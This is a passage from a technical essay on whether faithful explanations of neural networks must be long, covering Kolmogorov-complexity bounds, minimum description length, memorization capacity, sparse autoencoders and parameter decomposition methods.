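They measure interpretability by length. Nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read, so an impossibility proof only has to rule out short ones. They calculate that someone reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, which would take seven years to read.

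With |e| measured in bits, their inequality is

log₂ 1/Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ K(y|x) − c.

The first term is the log perplexity, which is small when the system gives answer y a high probability. K(y|x) is the complexity of the answer given the question, and c is the same for every system, question and answer. The inequality holds for a local explanation, which covers the system's answers to only one question. An explanation of the whole system must be at least as long, up to a constant, because anyone who has it can work out the answers to that question.

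Averaging over questions and correct answers gives the theorem, which Suzuki and Wang call a quadrilemma. If the answers are complex on average and the system predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation can't be short.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that outputs the answer y to a question x. Anyone with the question and the explanation can compute the probability of every possible answer. The proof assigns the answers non-overlapping intervals between 0 and 1, each as long as the answer's probability. Specifying a point in the interval for y takes about log₂ 1/Q(y|x) bits plus a few more, so likely answers have short codes. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoder form a program that outputs y from x, which by definition can't be shorter than K(y|x). The additional logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

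Suzuki and Wang show that the complexity of the true distribution of answers, K(P), doesn't work as a measure of the task. A system whose explanation is shorter than K(P) can't match P exactly, so its predictions can't be perfect, but they can be almost perfect. Consider a coin whose probability of heads matches 0.5 to twenty decimal places and then continues with a billion arbitrary digits. The distribution is enormously complex, but "a fair coin" predicts the tosses as well as anyone could notice. Suzuki and Wang start from a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that is very complex. Anyone with a program for the altered distribution can find the complex answer by looking for the difference, so K(P) is at least about as large as that answer's complexity. If the amount moved is small enough, the simple distribution remains as close to optimal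 as one likes.

### How much length the theorem forces

The theorem is sound, but the bound is small. A program can always produce the answer y by containing it word for word, so K(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token needs at most 16.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs at most 16,600 bits, or about two kilobytes. Even if the answer were a random string that the system predicted perfectly, the inequality would require only about two kilobytes of explanation, which takes around two minutes to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang use.

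The constant may reduce even that bound to nothing. In the derivation, it includes three times the length of the interpretation program, so a four-kilobyte interpreter lowers the bound by at least twelve kilobytes. For the four-number network, an answer has only 6 bits, so the theorem sets no minimum length for an explanation.

The theorem gives larger bounds when many questions are asked at once, which it allows because a list of questions counts as a single question. Suppose a system has memorized the ten-digit telephone numbers of a million people, with no rule connecting names to numbers. One number has about 33 bits, so asking for one number can't force the explanation to be longer than that. The full list has about 33 million bits, and an explanation of the whole system has to contain nearly all of them if the system is always right. When the question covers all the inputs of the four-number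 network, and the network's own outputs are the answers, the inequality gives |e| ≥ K(f) up to logarithmic terms, which is Rao's result.

If the correct answer is the true maximum, the bound shrinks to almost nothing, because max(x) produces every correct answer. The bound therefore depends on how hard the task is. A network can be much more complicated than its task, and a completely faithful explanation of it still has to reproduce its mistakes.

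In this theorem, unpredictability counts as complexity but doesn't make explanations longer. If the right answer to every question is 1,000 fresh coin tosses, K(y|x) is about 1,000 bits. The best possible system gives each sequence the same probability, so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The explanation only has to supply the difference, which is about zero, and "every sequence is equally likely" is short and completely faithful. An explanation has to be long only to cover the part of the answers that a system can predict but that no short program can derive from the questions.

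Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection and prove that such a part can be arbitrarily large. Their example is an environment with a single fixed answer, a long string that no short program produces. The environment has no uncertainty, yet any system that gets it right must in effect store the string. For language, they concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity in practice. They instead hypothesize that no short program can generate text well enough, because no text generator did so before large language models. This evidence has the same weakness as Hinton's remark about pedestrians.

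Both papers nevertheless draw conclusions for regulation. Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful, and Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error. The advice may well be right in practice, but it assumes that the shortest exact description of a capable system is too long for people to understand, which neither proof establishes.

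### Parts missing from the count

A short explanation may omit much of what a reader needs to use it. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* (2026) concerns stand-alone explanations, which take inputs, produce outputs and allow checking without access to the original model. Such an explanation is an executable package that contains the visible rule as well as any decoders, adapters that convert inputs and outputs, selectors that determine which region a rule covers, corrections for the rule's errors, and a certificate for checking the result.

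The paper represents the behavior as a finite set of recorded inputs and outputs. It proves that any exact, verifiable package can be compiled into a simulator that reproduces those records. Since the simulator is itself a program with that behavior, the package can't be much smaller than the shortest such program, apart from constant coding overheads. The proof idea resembles that of the complexity gap theorem, and the result has the same limitation. The shortest program might be far smaller than the network, in which case a small package is possible. The paper also reports experiments on a variety of models, which showed large accounting gaps once the omitted lengths were added back to the total.

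In practice, the rule for what counts toward an explanation's length matters more than the lower bound. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain direction among a network's internal values signals legal text. The label "legal text" takes 80 bits. To apply it to a new document without the network, a reader also needs the direction and a way to compute those internal values from the document. The direction takes 65,536 bits in a network with 4,096 channels at 16 bits each, and the computation may involve most of the layers below. If the rule treats the original model as given, as much interpretability work does, neither counts toward the length. An explanation that looks a thousand times shorter than the network may then be short mostly because it relies on the network without counting it.

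Leaving out the selector, which chooses the rule for each input, can hide even more of an explanation's length. For the four-number network, "copy the first number" is a correct local rule for almost every input whose first number is the largest, and three similar rules cover the other positions. Two bits are enough to name one of the four rules, but choosing the right one for an input means finding the largest number, which is the whole task. The selector is short here because a short program can find the largest number. If the choice of rule followed no pattern, recording it would take 2 bits for each input, or 33.6 million bits in all, about 126 times the length of the weights.

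### Partial and approximate explanations

One can still defend short explanations by arguing that nobody needs a perfect one. Rao's complexity gap theorem does not rule out a short explanation that is wrong on just one input, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for an application, and leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. Rao likewise argues that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in the region of interest.

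Local explanations are short, but they may reveal very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, given the class of functions the model might belong to. Many popular methods fail this test on complex functions. A gradient explanation gives the slope of the output at one input, and a counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different output. Both are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the input features, is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

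The same methods become informative on restricted classes, such as functions with low gradients and curvatures or trees of bounded depth. If a function can't curve much, a reader can use its slope at one point to predict roughly what it does nearby. This limit on curvature is then part of the background knowledge, and someone has to establish it for the network in question.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* sets a similar condition on the defender's reply. Local and approximate explanations help only when the selector, the adapter or the disagreement set is itself simple. The disagreement set, D, consists of the inputs on which the explanation g and the network f differ. For yes-or-no outputs, the reason for including it is easy to see. A program can compute f by running g and reversing the answer whenever the input belongs to D. Therefore

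K(D) ≥ K(f) − K(g) − c.

If the network is complex and the explanation is simple, the set D of inputs on which the explanation fails must be complex. With more than two possible outputs, the complexity can be in D, in the correct answers on D, or split between them.

Someone who only wants to know how often the four-number network outputs the largest number can use the rule, accept an error rate of 0.08% and ignore D. But knowing whether the rule holds for a particular input requires some description of D, and people often want an explanation because of rare failures.

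For the four-number network, the two likely sources of error mentioned earlier, small numbers and near-ties, would make part of D simple. But they cover only 4,320 inputs, so even if an average network failed on all of them, more than 9,000 errors would remain. Listing those would take about 166,000 bits if they had no pattern, which is well over half the length of the weights.

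## Length of the whole network in a fixed code

The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang refer to a shortest program that nobody can compute. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, replaces it with a length that anyone can calculate. A sender and a receiver first agree on a code, a rule that gives every model they might use its own string of bits. The sender then transmits a dataset x in two parts, first a model H and then the data with the model's help. The principle recommends the model that makes the whole message shortest:

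L(x) = min over H of { L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H) }.

L(H) is the model's description length, the number of bits needed to write the model in the agreed code. The second term is small when the model gives the data a high probability. The earlier description of the four-number network as a rule plus a list of exceptions is a two-part code of this kind. The rule is the model part and takes 144 bits, while the exceptions are the data part and take about 240,000 bits.

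The sender can easily calculate both terms for a given model by counting the model's bits and running it on the data to add up the second term. Every model in such a code finishes running, unlike some programs considered in Kolmogorov complexity, and only finitely many models have descriptions below a given length. Searching them all is still impractical, so researchers find a good model by training and treat its length as an upper bound on the minimum.

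The drawback is that the answer depends on the code. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because it applies only to machines that can imitate one another, and a format for storing weights can't imitate anything. Suppose a network's weights happened to spell out the binary digits of π. A short program could print them, but a code that spends 32 bits on each weight would give this network the same length as any other of its size. A fixed code does give an upper bound on the shortest program, since a decoder can turn the message back into weights:

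K(weights) ≤ L(weights) + |decoder|.

If every short description counts as an explanation, a short message refutes the claim that the network is incompressible, but a long message may only mean that the code suits the network badly.

### Coding a network with and without its weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes for sending the labels of a set of images to a receiver who already has the images. They used MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small photographs. Both have ten classes, so without a model each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

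| Code | MNIST labels, bits | CIFAR-10 labels, bits |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600,000 | over 428,000,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | over 14,000,000 |
| Noisy weights | 22,000 to 24,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |

At raw precision, the MNIST network takes more than 40 times as many bits as the labels it predicts. Engineers compress such networks by pruning, which removes weights, and by quantization, which rounds the rest to a few allowed values. The figures for compressed weights come from published work on these methods and omit the data part, so the true totals are higher. Even without the data part, the compressed networks are longer than a plain list of the labels.

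Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed the noisy-weight code in 1993. If small changes to a weight hardly affect the predictions, sending it to many decimal places wastes bits. The sender instead describes each weight by a bell curve with a center and a width, and the receiver obtains a random value from that curve. The number of bits needed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this curve and one that both sides agreed on in advance. A curve one sixteenth as wide as the agreed one takes about 4 bits on average, and a curve identical to the agreed one takes none.

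That takes fewer bits than sending the value itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) cites the bits-back argument as the justification. The sender must pick one value from each curve and can use the bits of an unrelated message to choose it. Once the receiver has the labels, it can reconstruct the curves and recover that message, so the sender can subtract the message's bits from the total.

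Prequential coding, the method from the earlier language-model experiments, sends no weights and charges only for prediction errors during learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives the total for the labels as

L = Σ log₂ 1/pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. To save computing time, Blier and Ollivier retrained only at set intervals. Their MNIST code needs about 0.07 bits per label, and the final network classifies 99.5% of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best prequential network reaches 93%, while the network with the shortest noisy-weight code stays below 67%. They could not explain why the noisy-weight code does so much worse, given that its training minimizes description length directly.

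The 4,100 bits cover the labels and the network together, but only for a receiver who has the 60,000 images and repeats the training. The code is a training recipe whose length counts only the labels, not a 500-byte description of the network. That length also includes the extra bits needed for early labels, while the network still predicts poorly. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed 5,000 images before its total code length fell below that of using no model, although its code length per label had already done so after 1,000.

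### Separating what generalizes from what is memorized

Blier and Ollivier measure the information in the weights alone by subtracting the code length of the training labels under the final network from the total prequential code length. A network that has memorized random labels scores high on this measure because the labels took many bits to encode when they first appeared but take almost none under the final network.

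Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the cost of new examples instead. For n training examples,

EDL = (total cost of the training labels at first sight) − n × (average cost of a new label under the final network).

Suppose 10,000 labels take an average of 0.8 bits each to encode during the first pass, and new labels take 0.5 bits each after training. The excess description length is then 3,000 bits. If the labels are random, it is about zero, because memorizing them doesn't help predict new ones. A network's weights can therefore contain a lot of information about their training set but almost none that generalizes.

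Excess description length depends on the training algorithm as well as the final network. Two training runs that end with equally good networks get different values if one learns faster. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a feature, because they want to know how efficiently training extracts information. It is a drawback for someone who wants to explain an existing network.

The measure is more useful for describing changes to a network. Donoway and colleagues study fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow task. They preview results from a companion paper in which small sets of added weights are enough for fine-tuning until the task requires too many bits per trainable weight. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when the model already has the skill and above 1 bit when it has to learn the skill. If the original model's length is not counted, the effect of fine-tuning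 may have a short description even when the model itself does not.

### Training for short descriptions

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses description length as a regularizer, a penalty added to the prediction error during training to discourage overfitting. It encodes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) gets a shorter code than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1117/50,000).

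They tested the penalty on six artificial languages, including strings of correctly nested brackets and a tiny fragment of English. For each language, they started from a small network that predicts it perfectly and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps the best, to search for improvements. They compared the description-length penalty with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares).

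For strings with two kinds of bracket, the perfect network takes 579 bits. The description-length penalty produced a network of 327 bits whose test error was 2% above the theoretical minimum. L1 produced one of 1,629 bits with an error 16% above the minimum, and L2 one of 2,248 bits with an error 21% above it. Abudy and colleagues conclude that only the description-length penalty reliably keeps or shortens perfect solutions. Here, however, it replaced the perfect network with a slightly worse one, because that saved 252 bits on the network and added only 9 bits to the encoding of the training data. With about 30 times as much data, the perfect network would have given the shorter total length. The principle therefore determines how much error is acceptable, based on the amount of data.

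Another experiment shows how much the code matters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights by tiny amounts. When it was started from a perfect network for strings of a's followed by equally many b's, the description length rose from 274 bits to between 5,500 and 5,900, while the test error stayed within 0.5% of the minimum. The description grew because the weights changed from short fractions to long ones. One would therefore have to search for simpler weights nearby before concluding that an ordinary trained network is long in this code. Abudy and colleagues couldn't use gradient descent for that search because their penalty isn't differentiable, and they tried only very small networks.

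They also warn that a sparse network, one with few connections, isn't necessarily simple, because a single weight could contain an entire corpus. The corpus can be written as a string of bits after the point in a binary fraction, which gives one weight between 0 and 1. L1 and L2 hardly penalize a weight that small, and a count of connections includes it as just one connection. A code measured in bits counts every digit. In practice, a 32-bit weight can't hold more than 32 bits, so hiding a large corpus would take many weights. But any measure that counts weights or connections has to limit the weights' precision or include that precision in the length.

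### Drawing a length-error curve

Quantization gives a simple way to draw a length-error curve for a trained network. Rounding every weight to the nearest of q values, spaced evenly over a range, reduces each weight to log₂ q bits. The curve plots the total number of bits against the increase in loss from rounding, measured for smaller and smaller q. It is an upper bound on the true curve, since a better code might reach the same loss with fewer bits.

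Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this for the Pythia family of language models, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each precision, they chose the range that gave the lowest loss. They then recorded the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5, which is about where the curves bend. This is a generous tolerance: in natural-log units, which are usual for such losses, an increase of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token by about 39%. Models became harder to compress over most of the training period they studied, which fits the idea that their weights held more information.

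Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, helps explain these curves. Suppose any setting is good enough if it raises the loss by less than ε. If the good settings fill a fraction v of the space of all settings, specifying one to this tolerance takes about log₂ 1/v bits. For small ε, this is roughly

λ log₂ 1/ε,

where λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, where every weight makes its own difference to the predictions, λ is half the number of weights. Reducing the tolerated error to a quarter then costs one more bit per weight. Neural networks have a smaller λ, because some combinations of weights can change with little or no effect, so extra accuracy costs fewer bits. On a logarithmic scale, λ is the slope of the length-error curve near zero error.

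Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ by sampling weight settings around the trained ones. Over selected stretches of training, the number of values each model needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of 0.98 or more. Their formula instead predicts that the logarithm of that number, the bits per weight, rises linearly with λ. The result is good evidence that λ and compressibility are related, but weaker evidence for the formula. They acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and may be biased.

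Rounding alone can make a network stored with 16-bit weights at most 16 times shorter, even if each weight is allowed only two values. The tolerance applies to loss on text, so a rounded model can score as well as the original while giving different answers.

That difference matters for the four-number network. The limit in its test is 26,600 bits, or about 3.2 bits per weight, so each weight can take at most nine values, even before counting the code that runs the network. Rounding the weights that coarsely might preserve the rule, but it would probably change the answers on near-ties, and the test permits only about 168 departures from the network's own answers.

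### Memorized facts as a floor

Like the telephone numbers in the earlier example, any unpredictable data that a network has memorized set a minimum length for an exact explanation. Suppose a random dataset x has H bits and takes only H − M bits with the network's help, so that the network holds M bits about it. Anyone with an exact explanation e of the network can reconstruct x from e and those H − M bits. Since almost no random string has a description much shorter than itself,

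|e| ≥ M − c,

where c is a small constant that covers the decoder. The exception is an explanation that contains the seed of the random number generator behind the data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured M for small transformers trained on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 704 bits per sequence. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at a capacity roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so the 16 extra bits per parameter added only 0.32 bits of capacity. These are lower bounds, since better-trained models might store more.

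One of these models has 6.86 million parameters and memorized 25.1 million bits, about 23% of the length of its 16-bit weights. No exact explanation of it can be ten times shorter than the network, so the incompressibility claim is true of this model by the earlier test's one-in-ten standard. This lower bound does not apply to the four-number network, because the correct answers in its training data follow a rule. If its 8,320 weights instead held random data at 3.83 bits each, they would contain about 32,000 bits, more than the test allows for an explanation.

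Other experiments give different capacities:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. Rounding the weights to 8 bits preserved this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied small sets of weights added to a pretrained model and obtained up to 2 bits per added parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, again as a lower bound.
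- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual capacity, summarizes earlier work as 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The results vary partly because the experiments stored different kinds of data and trained for different lengths of time. The counting rule also affects measured memory. In the adapter study, a sequence counts only if its code is shorter than 704 bits. With one pretrained model, the code was 1,068 bits long before training, and training on the largest dataset shortened it to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences. This was still above the threshold, so the adapter's measured memory was zero even though it had learned what random tokens look like.

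A network's capacity is the most it could memorize, but the floor depends on what it has memorized. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of facts, an eighth of its length at 16 bits per weight. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that this is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, models memorized less of individual passages once the data exceeded their capacity and they began to learn general patterns. The floor for a large language model could therefore be well below its capacity.

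If the target includes everything a network remembers, the incompressibility claim may well be true for the uninteresting reason that the network has memorized many facts. A telephone directory is also long, but that doesn't make it mysterious. An explanation could say how the network stores and retrieves facts and list the facts in an appendix. If the explanation can assume a reference work as background without counting its length, the appendix only has to record where the network differs from it.

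Hendrycks and Hiscott's edge cases may differ from entries in a directory, which a reader can check one at a time, because the way a network handles one unusual input may depend on many interacting features. A long list of independent facts and a set of interacting exceptions can have the same length in bits, but only the interacting exceptions would support their view that the model is too complex to understand.

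### A short file can explain nothing

The main objection to this approach is that a compressed weight file can be short without explaining anything. Blier and Ollivier regard their results as consistent with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's hypothesis that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, deny that the two are the same. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them in shorthand, but this would not have helped anyone understand the planets. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes compression possible, but data can also be compressed without one.

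Quantization and pruning shorten the description of the weights without explaining what the weights do. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, which shows how much a network's predictions improved but not how.

A compressed file proves that a short faithful description of the network exists, but an explanation that people can follow might have to be longer. Storing the four-number network's weights at 4 bits each instead of 32 would shrink the file to an eighth of its size, but a reader would still have to work out that the attention head favors larger numbers.

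## Length of a description of the network's internal parts

Explaining what a network's weights do, rather than just compressing them, requires a way to divide the network into parts. Several groups use description length to choose the division. Some divide the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, and others divide the weights.

### Activations as entries from a dictionary

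At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation vector. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers, and most of them have no clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few pieces that may be easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the activation x into a code of D numbers z₁ to z_D, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed vector from a dictionary and adds up the results:

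x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D.

Researchers then look at the inputs on which a dictionary entry is active and try to give it a name, such as "legal text".

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the code as a message to a receiver who has the dictionary. For each active entry, the sender needs log₂ D bits to say which entry it is and B bits for its coefficient. If L₀ entries are active on average, one activation takes about

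L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per coefficient and 14.6 bits to name each active entry, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. This is an upper bound, because a better code would give frequent entries shorter names. Sending all 768 activation values at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is about a quarter as long, but it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

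Researchers often compare SAEs by L₀ and reconstruction error alone, which favors larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary contains closer matches to each activation, so fewer entries give the same error. In the extreme case, the SAE is a lookup table whose dictionary contains every activation in the dataset, so L₀ is 1 and the error is zero.

The log₂ D term penalizes large dictionaries only weakly. If a larger dictionary reduced L₀ from 65 to 32, the message would still be shorter than 1,405 bits with 100 billion entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would take 13,993 bits per token. They get that figure by multiplying the 7 bits by the length of the entry's name, but their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. This is still longer than the SAE's message, but a lookup table only has to cover the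 dataset. For 500 million tokens, an entry's name takes 29 bits, so the table's message is much shorter than the SAE's.

The lookup table compares badly only when the description length includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary (the decoder) in their definition of length but then neglect it, because its length doesn't grow with the dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 entries, which takes 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or about a quarter of a bit for each of the 500 million tokens. But the lookup table has a separate entry for each token, so its dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token and makes the full description slightly longer than a plain list of the activations.

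### Choosing an SAE by its description length

An MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a fixed error tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues searched for one on the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes to the same reconstruction error and rounded the coefficients to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries gave small fragments of digits, while very wide ones gave entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had a width between these extremes, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but MNIST is an easy dataset. The GPT-2 figures are only an illustration and don't come from a search for the shortest code.

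Description length also helps determine when feature splitting is useful. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with several narrow ones. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can have one entry for each, or three entries that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry version always has a lower L₀, in this case 0.19 instead of 0.20. But the receiver has to learn whether each entry is active, which takes 0.95 bits per input for three entries and 0.94 for two. The description is therefore slightly shorter with the two general entries. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three entries take 0.69 bits and the two still take 0.94, so adding a separate entry for "both" shortens the description.

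*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that replacing sparsity with description length avoids unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose dictionary size, and makes the explanation unique. It warns that the explanations might still be ad hoc, and leaves open how to ensure that the entries play a causal role in the model's behavior. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, supports the concern about size. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, reconstruction and automated ratings of interpretability generally improved, but most designs became worse at isolating individual concepts. The exception was a hierarchical design that learns general and specific entries together. Ayonrinde and colleagues had also suggested hierarchies, because the message gets shorter if the code mentions "bird" only when "animal" is active.

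A short and accurate code can still mix concepts. If two concepts usually occur together, a single entry for both uses one fewer active entry and causes errors only when they occur apart. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring each entry to represent one concept cannot improve the best combination of sparsity and error. In their simplified model, the requirement makes that combination strictly worse whenever the best SAE mixes concepts. They measure length by the number of active entries and don't count the dictionary, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a full count in bits. The example of A and B suggests that a full count has the same problem, since "both" got its own entry only because it was common.

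The best code also depends on the shape of the pieces. The orientation of a curve in an image varies continuously, so a single direction may not capture it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks and uses a code that selects whole blocks. At 7 bits per coefficient, naming three separate entries from a dictionary of 25,000 and giving their coefficients takes about 65 bits. If the dictionary is grouped into blocks of three, one name covers all three entries and the total falls to about 34 bits. All three of the paper's block designs described activations from DINOv3, a vision model, in fewer bits than ordinary SAEs, and concepts typically took two to four dimensions.

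Even a perfect dictionary of activations would leave out how the network computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's. The dictionaries are also large. Dictionaries with 25,000 entries for each of GPT-2's 12 layers would contain 230 million numbers, nearly twice as many as the model's 124 million weights.

### Weights as a sum of components

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

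θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning low rank. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so its output depends on only one direction in the input and always lies along one direction. A rank-one matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns can be described with 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

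For an input x, the description length is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank(P_c)),

where the sum covers only the components that matter on x. As in an SAE, log₂ C bits name the component. The constant α is the number of bits for each rank-one piece. Two pieces that always matter together should form one component, because they then share a name. If α is zero, the shortest description treats the whole network as one component, and as α grows the components break up into rank-one pieces. The method therefore leaves the level of detail to the researcher.

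Braun and colleagues estimated each component's effect from the slope of the network's output, kept the few with the largest effects, and trained those to reproduce the output on their own. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to guess how many components matter per input, and the slope can be a poor estimate of a component's effect.

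Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the method needs by using only rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents. A learned function gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 is therefore unchanged, and one with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training keeps the output close to the original network's and pushes the importances toward zero. The new method worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two that the attribution-based method could hardly handle.

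Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD (for "adversarial parameter decomposition"), adds a search for the most damaging removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the token embeddings, which contain the rest. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, and on average 205 mattered at each token position.

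### One made-up component per input

The search for damaging removals answers an objection raised in the paper. Suppose someone invents a component θ_x for every training input x and chooses its values so that the network gives the right output on x when it runs on θ_x alone. One last component contains the original weights minus all the invented ones, and it never counts as important. The components then add up exactly to the network, only one matters on each input, and every training output is right. Yet anyone could construct them from the outputs alone. They form a lookup table, which doesn't explain how the network works or what it does on new inputs.

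For the four-number network, 64 such components are enough to reproduce its answers. Component k is a set of weights that makes the network answer k for every input. Naming the right component for an input takes 6 bits, the same as naming the answer. Whatever chooses the component therefore does the whole task, as the uncounted selector did in the earlier example of copying one of four numbers.

VPD rules this out by requiring that researchers can remove the unimportant components in any combination, not just all at once. If S(x) is the set of components that matter on x, then

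f(x | S) ≈ f(x | θ) for every set S that contains S(x),

where f(x | S) is the network's output when its weights are the sum of the components in S. The same must hold when components are only partly removed.

The 64 made-up components fail this test. On an input whose answer is 5, component 5 matters and component 40 doesn't, so their sum must still produce the answer 5. On an input whose answer is 40, the same sum must produce 40. But neither component depends on the input, so their sum produces the same answer both times.

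The requirement also lets explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of many. If one set of components explains x₁ and another explains x₂, the two sets together give approximately the right output on both. Combining the sets for all inputs gives one set of components that works on every input, without a selector.

It also discourages feature splitting, since extra components that fit only a few inputs would disturb the others when present. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, used nearly all their dictionary entries, whatever the dictionary's size.

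### How far VPD met the requirement

VPD only partly met the requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary adjust the removals step by step to change the output as much as possible, using the same removals for all 128 sequences in a batch. They measured the change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network's predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
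| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming the usual natural-log units. After 160 steps, the adversary had made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing by changing only subcomponents that supposedly didn't matter.

Less hostile removals did much less harm. Random removals raised the network's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94. The original network had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents per token thus capture much of the network's behavior, but far from all of it.

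Complete robustness to the removal of inactive components may be the wrong goal. A network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons, and the inactive ones then add small amounts of noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive components each change an output by 0.001, half of them upward and half downward. Their effects cancel, and removing a random subset typically changes the output by less than 0.1, but an adversary could change it by 5 by removing all the downward ones. A rule that forbids this would count all 10,000 as important, making the description very long even though the noise normally cancels out.

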